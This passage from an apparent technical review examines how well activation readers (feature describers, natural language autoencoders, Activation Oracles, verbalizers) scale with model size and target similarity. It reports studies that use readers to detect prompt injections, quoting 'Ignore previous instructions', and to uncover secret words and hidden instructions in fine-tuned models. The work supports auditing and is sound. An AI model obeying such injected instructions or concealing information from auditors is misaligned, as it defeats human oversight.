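Percentages are a poor scale for detecting a plateau, because they have to flatten out as they approach 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the share of correct answers, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are

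L(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The log-odds are zero at 50% and have no upper limit. The gain from size is then the slope between two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters:

slope = [L(p₂) − L(p₁)] / [log₁₀ N₂ − log₁₀ N₁]

A constant slope means every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. At a plateau, the slope is close to zero.

The quarter-depth scores of 19.6%, 32.9% and 48.1% correspond to log-odds of −1.41, −0.71 and −0.08. From 1B to 4B, the log-odds rise by 0.70 while log₁₀ N rises by 0.60, which gives a slope of 1.16. From 4B to 27B, they rise by 0.64 while log₁₀ N rises by 0.83, which gives a slope of 0.77. A tenfold increase in size would therefore multiply the odds by about 3.2 in the lower range and 2.2 in the upper one.

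With 1,000 features in the test, the standard error is about 0.17 for the first slope and 0.11 for the second. The second slope is about seven standard errors above zero, so accuracy at this layer was still rising between 4B and 27B. The difference between the slopes is 0.39 with a standard error of about 0.25, which could be chance. Averaging the slopes over all four layers gives a clearer picture:

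| Test | Slope from 1B to 4B | Slope from 4B to 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.45 | 0.88 |
| Strict | 1.60 | 0.79 |
| Low-index | 1.33 | 1.46 |

The slope falls at every layer on the standard and strict tests, so the slowdown is probably more than sampling error. On the low-index test, the slope rises at three of the four layers. That test has only 200 features, so the rise could be noise, but the test results show no sign of a slowdown.

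One explanation for the difference is that bad labels limit the largest describer's score. Before filtering, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from the middle layer of the 27B model. They found no coherent pattern in 155 of them, and only 23 of the other 45 had accurate labels. Filtering removes many of these features, but probably not all. If some labels in a test are wrong, even a perfect describer can't reach 100%, and log-odds will flatten as accuracy approaches the lower ceiling.

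If only 60% of the labels in the standard test were attainable, the formula would use 0.6 − p instead of 1 − p. The two quarter-depth slopes would then be 1.52 and 1.45, and the slowdown would almost disappear. At the other three layers, the slowdown would shrink but remain. Nobody has measured the true ceiling, but it must be at least 52.3% at a quarter depth, because the 27B describer reached that score with 48,000 training pairs.

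Fitting a curve doesn't reveal the ceiling either. A common formula for a quantity that levels off is

p(N) = c − b · N^(−α)

where c is the ceiling and b and α control how quickly accuracy approaches it. The formula has three unknowns, so it can pass exactly through the three quarter-depth scores. The fit gives a ceiling of about 111%, which is impossible. If the 4B score had been 1.5 points higher, which is about one standard error, the fitted ceiling would have been 71%. The three scores are thus compatible with a plateau well below 100% and with no plateau at all.

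The SAEs add more uncertainty. Meng and colleagues gave their best 27B describer features from a different SAE for the same layer, with 65,000 features instead of 262,000. The describer was unchanged, but its standard score rose from 52.3% to 64.4% and its low-index score fell from 80.5% to 56.5%. At a quarter depth, the 4B and 27B describers differ by 15 points on the standard test. A difference between their SAEs could account for much of that gap, or could make the gap smaller than it would otherwise be.

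The 27B model was also trained with a lower learning rate, 0.000015 compared with 0.00005 for the other two. If that rate was too low, the largest describer scored lower than it could have, and part of the slowdown comes from training. The team trained each configuration only once, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown.

Even so, the SAEs probably do not explain the whole trend. The twelve configurations use twelve different SAEs, and the larger model scored higher at every layer and on every test. The SAEs alone could produce this result only if the features of larger models were consistently easier to describe.

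### Autoencoders for three Claude models

Results for natural language autoencoders are less consistent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 rebuilt activations less well than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, yet its descriptions were the most useful on four of five tests.

All three autoencoders had the same training data and read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. But their training budgets differed, and reconstruction keeps improving with more training, so that difference alone could explain the gaps between their curves. Anthropic doesn't publish these models' parameter counts, so we can't calculate how much reconstruction changes with model size. The two Haiku models had similar reconstruction curves despite being from different generations.

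A more capable model could well produce both a lower reconstruction score and a better description. All three readers must keep their descriptions under 500 tokens. Suppose a Haiku activation contains ten equally important details and the description recovers seven, while an Opus activation contains fifteen and the description recovers nine. The FVE would be 0.7 for Haiku and 0.6 for Opus, although the Opus description is more informative.

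Larger models' activations are harder to compress with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour, Tillman and colleagues, 2024) held constant the number of features that could be active at once and found that larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. Increasing the SAE's size also reduced the error more slowly for larger models. An SAE doesn't write descriptions, so a poor command of language can't explain this result, which makes it more plausible that the low Opus score reflects richer activations. The comparison is imperfect because a natural language autoencoder gets more capable along with its target, whereas researchers set an SAE's size separately.

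The better results on the four tests are also hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so better text inversion could explain part of the Opus reader's advantage. They suspect that a reader with only one activation can infer less than a model with the whole text, but the tests don't measure how much the reader infers.

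On one classification test, the Opus reader improved only from 83% to 86% during training. The team lists three possible reasons: the activation may lack the information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words even for an ideal reader. A better underlying model would not help with the first two.

### Released autoencoders for four open models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and two later studies compared all four. The largest model is ten times the size of the smallest, and each autoencoder reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through its model. But only the two Gemma models come from the same company and family, so differences in how companies train their models can look like an effect of size.

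*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that FVE on the original models rises with size, the opposite of what happened with Opus. Using a more capable model therefore doesn't generally lead to a low FVE. FVE depends on the model family, the amount of training and the texts that supply the activations, and it can't be used to compare readers of different sizes.

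The same study also tested whether the readers could describe the result of adding and subtracting word activations. For example, researchers subtracted "man" from "king", added "woman", and checked whether the description contained "queen". When the activations came from the word's own position, all four readers named the right word in 80% to 87% of their descriptions. Size made little difference, perhaps because the task was easy enough for the smallest reader.

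At the last token before the model's reply, only the 70B reader reliably named the right word, doing so in 87% of descriptions. It may have been the only reader able to extract the word there. Or Llama may be the only one of the four models that carries the word's meaning forward to that token, in which case the other readers had nothing there to extract.

For secret words, the researchers used 20 Taboo versions of each model. They subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's and gave the difference to the reader. They counted a success if any of four descriptions contained the secret. At each model's best token position, the 7B reader succeeded more often than the 12B one, and the 27B reader more often than the 70B one. The 12B reader was the weakest overall, so the larger model did better within the Gemma family.

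The 70B reader may have had a harder task. Fine-tuning on Taboo moved Llama's activations about twice as far as the other models' activations, even on prompts unrelated to the game. On these prompts, FVE fell by 0.075 for Llama and rose by 0.045 to 0.091 for the other three. The Llama autoencoder also lost more FVE than the others for the same amount of movement. It was therefore more sensitive to fine-tuning of the target, which may have nothing to do with how well the underlying model understands language.

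Researchers compared the same four readers on prompt injection in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction inside text that the model is supposed to process, such as a film review. The researchers generated a description at every token and asked a judge whether it indicated an embedded instruction. The table shows how often the judge said yes at tokens inside the attacker's text and at other tokens in the same user message:

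| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the attacker's text | 34.3% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 23.3% |
| Elsewhere in the message | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The smallest reader correctly detected embedded instructions most often, but the two larger readers raised far fewer false alarms. So size appears to help if we count false alarms, but not if we count only correct detections. Within the Gemma family, the larger reader did better on both measures, though only slightly better on detections.

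Descriptions that plainly called the text an injected or overriding instruction were rare for every model, and their frequency showed no trend with size. They appeared at 45, 181, 5 and 137 of roughly 110,000 positions for the four models, from smallest to largest. All four readers did better when the attacker's text contained a phrase such as "Ignore previous instructions" than when it only stated a new task. Part of their success may therefore come from reconstructing nearby words, which all four can do.

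### Activation Oracles from 8 to 70 billion parameters

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles from open models of 8, 9 and 70 billion parameters on the same mixture of data. Their main secret-keeping tests can't show the effect of size because each used only one model. The tests of playing Taboo and hiding the user's gender used the 9B model, and the test of following secret instructions in an encoded part of the prompt used the 70B model.

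The team used PersonaQA with all three models, so their results can be compared. Oracle training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14%, and the 70B oracle had no clear advantage over the two smaller ones. At first glance, accuracy appears to plateau at or below 8 billion parameters.

However, the activations may be responsible for the plateau. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the questions as yes-or-no. The team suspects the models did not store the facts robustly. If an activation taken at a person's name contains few of the facts, a larger oracle can't recover many more of them. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle scored much higher, which is also evidence against a general plateau at 14%, although its training also differed.

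The forced-choice Taboo scores from Torrielli and colleagues also do not rise with model size. They decline slightly, but each oracle read a different layer, which could easily explain the decline.

### The range of sizes tested so far

None of these studies shows that larger underlying models eventually stop producing better readers. Where accuracy stayed flat or fell, the model family, the layer or the facts stored in the target changed along with the reader. In the only series that used one family and one training recipe, accuracy was still rising at the largest size.

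That series ends at 27 billion parameters, so accuracy for larger models is uncertain. A describer built from a 270-billion-parameter model would score about 67% on the standard test if the slope at a quarter depth stayed at 0.77, but 48% if a plateau began immediately after 27 billion. The existing scores don't strongly support either prediction.

The strongest models are also missing from the comparisons. The most capable underlying model with published test results is Opus 4.6, which newer Claude models have overtaken. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to audit one of these, Claude Mythos Preview, but published an example of the autoencoder's output without test scores. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* used Claude Opus 5.5 to write some of its test prompts, but its largest reader was based on Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model.

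## Changing the reader while the target stays fixed

In self-reading, a larger reader always comes with a larger target. To separate the two, researchers can save the activations of one target and train readers from several underlying models on the same saved vectors. The best accuracy that any reader could reach is then the same for all of them. Suppose two readers have accuracies a₁ and a₂, their underlying models have ceilings a_U1 and a_U2, and training leaves them g₁ and g₂ short of those ceilings. Then

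a₁ − a₂ = (a_U1 − a_U2) − (g₁ − g₂)

The content limit no longer appears. The first bracket is the difference in capability, and the second is the difference in how well training worked.

The second bracket is hard to keep small when the reader and the target are different models. The 17th number in a Llama activation has no particular relation to the 17th number in a Qwen activation, and the two lists may have different lengths. A reader built from a different model therefore needs a projection to translate the target's coordinates into its own, which a copy of the target doesn't need. If the projection is poor, even a very capable reader will give bad answers. This is a training limit, but in a table of scores it looks the same as a weak reader.

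An older method gives the explaining model text instead of vectors, so no translation is needed. Bills and colleagues (2023) had one language model explain another's individual neurons using passages that activated them, and varied the sizes of the two models separately. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a course page, explanations improved slowly as the explaining model grew, but scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. If activation readers behave the same way, scaling up a model that reads its own activations would mix these two opposite effects.

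### Five underlying models for one Llama target

Li and colleagues, who trained the feature describers for Llama-3.1-8B, kept that model as the target and changed the reader. They were testing what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

They built readers from the target itself, from its close predecessor Llama-3-8B, from the chat version Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Qwen3-8B and from Llama-3.1-70B. Readers that needed a projection got one matrix for each layer of the target, trained together with the reader. For the 70B reader, the team tried two starting points. One was a matrix of random numbers. The other was a matrix Π that they had first trained on web text to minimise

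‖h_E − Π h_M‖

where h_M is the target's activation and h_E is the 70B model's own activation on the same text. This pre-trained projection converts a target activation into an estimate of what the 70B model would have computed itself.

All the readers trained only on SAE features and their labels. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,550 features they had held out, on full activations from web text, and on activation differences. An activation difference is the change in the target's activation when one sentence replaces another that differs in a single fact, such as "Rome is the capital of" for "Paris is the capital of". For the held-out features, GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched the existing label. The simulator score, the correlation between predicted and real activity, covers all three kinds of vector. The table shows both scores multiplied by 100:

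| Reader or baseline | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (self-reading) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
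| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The 70B model is much more capable than the 8B target at ordinary language tasks, but with a random projection it was the worst of the trained readers on every test. On full activations it scored 12.6, about a quarter of the self-reader's 49.7.

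The nearest-neighbour baseline uses no reader. It finds the training feature whose direction has the largest inner product with the new vector and copies that feature's label. On full activations it scored 38.9, higher than Qwen3-8B and both versions of the 70B reader. An untrained copy of the target also beat all three, though its score of 43.3 is inflated because Li and colleagues tried five scales for each inserted vector and kept the best result. The activations clearly held enough information for a much higher score than the foreign readers got.

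### How much the projection explains

A random matrix that maps 4,096 numbers to 8,192 loses almost no information in principle, because different inputs give different outputs. A reader with enough training could therefore undo the projection. But the 70B model has learned to process vectors laid out in its own way, and a random projection puts the information in a layout the model was not trained on.

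The pre-trained projection fixes part of this problem without changing the underlying model. On full activations, it raised the 70B reader's score by 21 points, closing 57% of the gap to the self-reader. It closed 83% of the gap on the judge's score for features and 42% on activation differences. On the simulator score for features, the 70B reader scored about the same as the self-reader (45.2 versus 45.1). The shortfalls that the pre-trained projection removed were therefore due to training. Someone who had tested only the random projection could have concluded that a larger underlying model makes a worse reader.

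However, the tie on the simulator score is weak evidence about capability. The existing Neuronpedia labels scored only 43.3, less than the readers trained on them, so both readers may be close to the highest score attainable with this simulator. The judge's score has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and found that only about 27% were the reader's mistakes. Bad labels accounted for around 43%, and the rest came from the judge's mistakes and from features too rarely active to characterise. A more capable reader would therefore have had little room to score higher on these tests.

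LoRA may have contributed to the 70B reader's remaining deficit. Li and colleagues used it for the 70B model and full fine-tuning for most of the others. The 8B self-reader did equally well with either method, but it has no projection, so that comparison does not test how LoRA affects one. In the 70B runs, they trained the projection itself through low-rank updates, which can correct a random matrix only along a limited number of directions. This limit could account for much of the difference between the two 70B runs, since a matrix that starts out nearly right needs less correction.

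The pre-trained projection can also lose information. Least-squares training keeps the parts of the target's activation that help predict the 70B model's activation and shrinks the rest. If the two models encode some information in ways that no single matrix can relate, the reader receives that information weakly or not at all. This could explain why the 70B reader caught up on features but stayed 16 points behind on full activations, which mix many kinds of information. Too little training on full activations or a poorly chosen learning rate for the larger model could also explain the gap. The experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

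The cause of the Qwen result is also unclear. Li and colleagues list Qwen3-8B among the models that need a projection because their vectors differ in length from the target's, but elsewhere give its vector length as 4,096, the same as the target's. Either way, Qwen had to learn the target's coordinates from labelled features alone. When the team cut the training data to 1,024 features per layer, less than 1% of the total, the self-reader scored about 44 points on full activations, 89% of its final score, while Qwen scored about 10, or 46% of its final score. One would expect this gap if Qwen had to use its examples to learn the target's coordinates, while the self-reader could use them to learn to describe activations.

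### Privileged access without being the same model

Li and colleagues conclude that models are better explained by fine-tuned versions of themselves than by other models. But in their results, the reader does not have to be the target, because Llama-3-8B, a separate release, matched the self-reader on all four scores. Llama-3-8B has the same architecture and nearly the same training history as the target, so their activations are very similar.

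The team measured this similarity by taking the inner product of the two models' activations on the same text and by checking whether the target's SAE features are active on the same tokens in both models.

| Reader's underlying model | Feature activity | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 54.3% | 21.5% |
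| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Readers with more similar activations generally wrote better descriptions, and the order of the table exactly matches the order of the scores on full activations. However, this correlation is based on only four models, three of them from one family. The 70B reader is also an exception on the simulator score for features, where it does as well as Llama-3-8B despite far lower similarity.

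The measures also depend on the coordinates each model uses to store information. If Qwen stored exactly what Llama stores but with every axis rotated, both similarities would be near zero, even though one matrix could translate perfectly between the models. Qwen's 0.1% therefore means that it can't use Llama's vectors untranslated, not that the two models represent different things. A trained Qwen reader still scores 70.3 with the judge, only six points below the self-reader.

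When Gemma-2-9B was the target, a reader built from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct matched the existing labels better than one built from Gemma-2-9B itself, scoring 57.1 against 43.5. A reader built from Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely above the nearest-neighbour look-up. Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities gained from instruction training mattered more here than the slight loss of similarity to the target. So the quality of the underlying model can matter more than an exact match. But the two Gemma models have the same size and architecture, and longer fine-tuning might have brought the Gemma-2-9B reader up to the level of the Instruct one. In the Llama experiment, instruction training gave no comparable benefit.

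### Predicting what an intervention will do

Li and colleagues also tested privileged access with two tasks in which the reader predicts the target's behaviour. For these tasks, they used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as both reader and target, in all four combinations.

The first task is activation patching. Researchers run the target on one sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", while replacing some of its activations with those from another, such as "Rome is the capital of". The reader receives the first sentence, the location of the change and the inserted activation, and has to predict whether the target's answer will change and to what. The percentages count predictions that were right in full:

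| Target | Self-reader | Foreign reader | Self-reader without the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 45.2% |

The self-reader scores 9.9 points higher on one target and 6.9 points higher on the other. If one of the two models were simply a better reader, that would widen the gap on one target and narrow it by the same amount on the other, so the average of 8.4 points is a fair estimate of the advantage of matching the reader to the target.

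Little of that advantage seems to come from reading the inserted activation. Self-readers that never received it still beat foreign readers that did, and adding it improved the self-readers by only about four points. A copy of the target can process the sentence, reach much the same internal state and estimate how stable the target's answer is, whereas a foreign model has to learn from examples how the target behaves.

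In the second task, input ablation, the reader receives no activation. It gets a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B" and must predict how the target would answer without the hint. Self-readers again did better, with 83.4% against 58.1% for the Qwen target and 63.8% against 56.7% for the Llama target. These results show an advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour, but they don't measure how well it decodes a vector. Only the feature-description experiment directly tests activation reading, and in that experiment the self-reader's advantage shrinks when the translation improves.

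### A larger adapter trained in two stages

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt to make foreign readers work. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* groups it with the earlier method Rep2Text because both use a trained adapter to convert one model's activations into inputs for another. The Universal Activation Verbalizer's adapter is a small network that expands one activation into a series of vectors and feeds them into the reader's embedding layer as if they were words.

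The adapter first multiplies h by a large matrix and cuts the result into several context vectors, C. A set of learned queries Q, one for each output vector, then collects information from them by attention. Leaving out the normalisation steps, each attention head computes

softmax(Q′K′ᵀ / √d) V′

where Q′ is a learned transformation of the queries, K′ and V′ are learned transformations of C, and d is the width of the head. The softmax turns the products of queries and keys into weights that add up to one, so each query takes its own weighted mixture of the context. The default adapter repeats this step twice and has 241 million trainable parameters.

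In the first of two training stages, the reader stays frozen while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the text that led to the activation. This stage uses 469,000 passages of at most 64 tokens. In the second stage, the adapter and a LoRA add-on in the reader train together on about 950,000 questions and answers about such passages. The adapter thus learns to translate the target's activations using unlabelled text, which is plentiful, and the reader doesn't have to learn the target's coordinates from the questions. Skipping the first stage made the answers worse, and more so with the full set of questions than with about half of them. Increasing the number of questions in steps from 200,000 to 951,000 also improved the answers.

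The readers then answered 1,500 questions about the topics, facts or overall gist of passages, using one activation per passage. The scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words the two share, token F1 counts shared words in any order, and BERTScore compares meanings using another model's word vectors.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, self-reading gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.286. A reader built from Qwen3-4B, a model from a different family and half the size, scored 0.274, about the same as an Activation Oracle that read its own activations without translation (0.273). In a paired comparison, the self-reader led the Qwen reader by 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.022). With Gemma-3-4B as the target, self-reading had no reliable lead. Self-reading helped most consistently with specific facts, where small translation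 errors are likely to matter most.

The researchers also froze a reader's LoRA add-on after training it on one target, then trained only a new adapter for another target. A Qwen3-4B reader whose add-on was trained on the Llama target scored 0.260 ROUGE-L on Qwen3-4B's activations, slightly above the 0.254 of a reader trained on those activations from the start. When the add-on was instead trained on Qwen3-4B's activations, the reader scored 0.257 on the Llama target, below the 0.274 of a reader trained on that target from the start. Most of what a reader learns about answering questions seems to carry over between targets, with the adapter supplying what is specific to each one.

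### Reader size with the target fixed

In the same project, researchers trained readers from four sizes of Qwen3 on activations from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of these readers is a copy of the target, so all four need its activations translated. The last row shows the self-reader for comparison.

| Underlying model | Validation loss | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
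| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.294 | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (self-reading) | – | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.379 |

Larger readers did better. In the published figures, the 8B reader beat the 4B reader on every measure of its answers except BERTScore, where the two were practically equal, although it is described in the paper's discussion as worse on all of them.

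Validation loss, which measures how poorly a reader predicts the reference answers, falls with each increase in model size. It falls at a rate of 0.34 per tenfold increase in parameter count from 0.6B to 4B, 0.25 from 4B to 8B and 0.24 from 8B to 14B. The rate drops after 4B and then holds nearly steady, so there is no plateau up to 14B parameters.

On ROUGE-L, the foreign 8B reader scores 0.003 below the self-reader of the same size, and the foreign 14B reader scores 0.010 above it. If the uncertainty is similar to that in the paired comparison above, the 0.010 lead is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce. Still, the larger foreign reader at least matched the self-reader, whereas the 70B model in the Llama experiment did so only on the simulator score for features.

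Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with activations. The researchers used Qwen3-14B to write the questions and reference answers. A reader built from Qwen3-14B tends to phrase things the same way, and every measure in the table rewards similar wording. This gives the largest reader an unfair advantage at what would otherwise be the most informative point on the curve. Larger readers may also be better at guessing answers without the activation. The researchers tested one fine-tuned reader this way, and it did fairly well at classification but poorly at facts and gist. Measuring how much guessing contributes to the trend would require running that control at all four sizes. The adapter also grows with the reader, because its output vectors have to match the reader's width.

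The gains are small compared with the remaining errors. Two judge models rated a Qwen3-4B reader's answers from 0 to 5, using 50 answers to factual questions and 50 about gist. For factual questions, 64% to 70% of answers scored at least 3 for topic, but only 24% to 30% did for detail. For gist, no more than 6% scored at least 3 for detail. In one case, the reference described Syria withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon, but the answer described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. That answer could still earn partial credit on the automatic measures because it shares words with the reference.

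### Small readers for large targets

In the Universal Activation Verbalizer experiments, a small reader did best on the largest target model. With Qwen3-4B as the reader, ROUGE-L was 0.266 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.269 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.274 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.299 for Yi-1.5-34B, which is more than eight times the reader's size. If the capability of the reader's underlying model were a severe limit, the reader should have struggled most with the activations of much stronger models. A larger model's activation contains more numbers and may preserve more of the passage, but the targets also come from different model families, so it is hard to attribute the higher score to size alone.

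Using a small reader also saves computation. For Gemma-3-12B, each pass through the data in the second training stage took 26.5 GPU-hours with self-reading and 11.6 with the 4B reader. The 4B reader's validation loss was modestly higher, by 0.059, although losses from models that divide text into different tokens are not strictly comparable.

These results cover an easy case of a weaker model reading a stronger one. A four-billion-parameter model can understand almost any 64-token passage, so the reader only had to recover content that it could also have understood as text. An auditor of a frontier model might want to know about a plan or a piece of mathematics that the small reader couldn't follow even if it were written out. The results don't test this harder case, because a 34-billion-parameter model's activations on a short news item contain nothing that complex.

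In the forum post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), tsogt argues that weaker models can, in general, interpret larger ones. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, whatever their design or training data. If the hypothesis is right, translation between models should be possible even when their raw coordinates have near-zero similarity. But a weaker reader would still be unable to describe concepts that only the stronger model has, even with a perfect projection between the two. The claim is plausible for common concepts but untested for the rest, and the post's informal argument doesn't support it beyond what the measurements above show.

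A second forum post, by a self-described newcomer to interpretability, comes closer to an experiment. Researchers usually assume that a verbaliser of the kind built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can read only its own target. The newcomer took the released verbaliser for Gemma-3-27B and gave it features from Qwen2.5-7B without training it any further. The only new part was a matrix W that converts a Qwen activation q into a Gemma activation g, fitted on 1,000 sentences by ridge regression, which minimises

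Σ ‖W q − g‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the entries of W small, so that the matrix doesn't fit noise in the sample. The newcomer sent 45 Qwen features through the matrix and compared Gemma's descriptions with those from Qwen's own verbaliser. Descriptions of the same feature were more similar than descriptions of different features, by 0.16 in cosine similarity. The difference was 0.21 after mixing in an average activation to make the input look more natural. Both differences are well beyond chance.

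Meaning sometimes drifted, and one feature for food and recipes was described as being about preparing mushrooms. The post has no independent measure of accuracy, since Qwen's own verbaliser could be wrong about a feature. It also covers only one pair of models and a small, hand-picked set of features. The larger model was the reader, so the experiment doesn't test weak readers. Still, one matrix fitted on a thousand sentences was enough for a verbaliser to produce recognisable descriptions of another model's features, which makes it harder to believe that a verbaliser depends on special access to its own model.

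### Size against similarity

Li and colleagues found that a reader nearly nine times larger than its target did worse than a copy of the target, while in the Universal Activation Verbalizer experiments a reader less than twice the target's size did at least as well as a copy. Differences in how the readers were trained probably explain much of the contrast. Li and colleagues trained their readers built from other models to describe SAE features, then tested them on full activations, which those readers had not seen before. The Universal Activation Verbalizer was trained on hundreds of thousands of full activations and then tested on others of the same kind.

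Li and colleagues' readers differed much less on the kind of vector they had been trained on. With the pre-trained projection, the 70B reader was two points behind the self-reader by the judge's score and level with it by the simulator's. The 16-point gap appeared only on full activations. Similarity to the target therefore seems to help a reader mainly by letting it generalize to unfamiliar inputs and learn from fewer examples. Enough training on translation can replace most of that benefit.

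Once translation works, a larger underlying model seems to make a somewhat better reader. ROUGE-L rose by 0.022 from 4B to 14B, compared with 0.003 from matching the reader to the target at 8B. The 0.022 gain includes any benefit from better guessing and familiar phrasing, so the effect of capability on extraction could be much smaller. It is also unclear whether the single activation given to the Qwen3-4B reader still contained the details it missed in most of its rated answers.

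## Estimating what the activations contain

When a reader misses a detail, the activation it received may not have contained it. Testing other readers on the same activation can't rule this out, because they may all fail for the same reason. Researchers therefore need an estimate of the activation's content that doesn't depend on the reader they are testing. Information theory gives an upper bound on what any reader can recover, and probes give some evidence of what the activation contains.

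### A bound that applies to every reader

Let Y be the fact an auditor wants to know about the target, such as which secret word a Taboo model has learned. Let H be the activations the reader receives, and let A be its answer. The mutual information I(Y; H) measures, in bits, how much knowing H reduces the uncertainty about Y. If the reader's only evidence about Y comes through H, then

I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; H)

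A reader can combine and rephrase what it receives, but its answer can't carry more information about the target's state than the activations do. This limit follows from the data processing inequality.

The inequality also limits accuracy. With 20 equally likely secret words, the uncertainty is about 4.3 bits. If the activations carry only one bit about the word, no reader, however large, can name it more than about 45% of the time, and a reader can reach 45% only if the information takes a favourable form. If the bit only shows which half of the list the word is in, the best possible accuracy is 10%.

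Giving a reader more activations can't lower the best possible accuracy, because an ideal reader could ignore the extra ones. So if a reader does better with some of the activations than with all of them, missing information can't explain the difference. Karvonen and colleagues found such a case with an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data. Its accuracy was 4.4% when it received activations from the whole Taboo prompt, and 21.6% when it received only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The whole prompt includes that token, so at least 17 points of the whole-prompt error came from the reader's training or capability.

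Most tests showed the opposite, with the whole prompt giving better results than a single token. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues also found that the number of false claims fell roughly linearly as the oracles received activations from more positions. They suggest that the relevant information may be spread over many tokens. If so, a reader that gets only one of those tokens can extract less, however capable it is.

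### Why the reader's own knowledge still matters

The data processing inequality limits how much information an answer carries, but a reader can get some answers right without conveying any information. If 15% of the people in a test like football best, a reader that always answers "football" is right 15% of the time, even though its answers have no mutual information with anyone's preference.

A reader can also combine what it learned in training with trivial information in the activation. For instance, the reader that Li and colleagues taught facts about invented people averaged 24% across the six attributes when the target had also learned the facts and 27% when it hadn't. This is consistent with the inequality because the activations contained each person's name, and the reader had learned which facts go with which name.

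Mutual information is therefore too generous a measure. A name identifies a person, so an activation that encodes the name has full mutual information with everything that depends on who the person is. An activation that preserves the text of a maths problem also contains the solution in this sense, even if the target could never find it. If "any reader at all" includes one that already knows every fact and can solve every problem, the ceiling a_max will often be 100%, so we have to specify which readers we allow to get a useful ceiling.

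### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this restriction into the definition of information. They start with a set V of allowed predictors. A predictor f receives an input x and gives each possible answer y a probability, written f[x](y). It can also predict without an input, written f[∅](y). The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach or approach:

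H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[∅](y) ]

The penalty −log f[x](y) is zero when the predictor gives the right answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Usable information is the reduction in the penalty that the input makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, it is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

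Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality, because computation can create it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. But an ordinary reader can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Similarly, the first layer of a target model receives all the words in the input, but a later layer may have computed what they imply and stored the result in a form that is easier to read.

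Suppose one number in an activation is +1 if the user supports a proposal and −1 if not, and a second number encodes in the same way whether the model's answer supports it. All four combinations are equally common, and an auditor wants to know whether the user and the model's answer agree. The product of the two numbers always shows whether they agree, so the activation has one bit of mutual information with agreement. A linear classifier can only add weighted versions of the two numbers, which is no better than guessing, so its usable information is zero. A reader that can compare the two numbers gets the whole bit.

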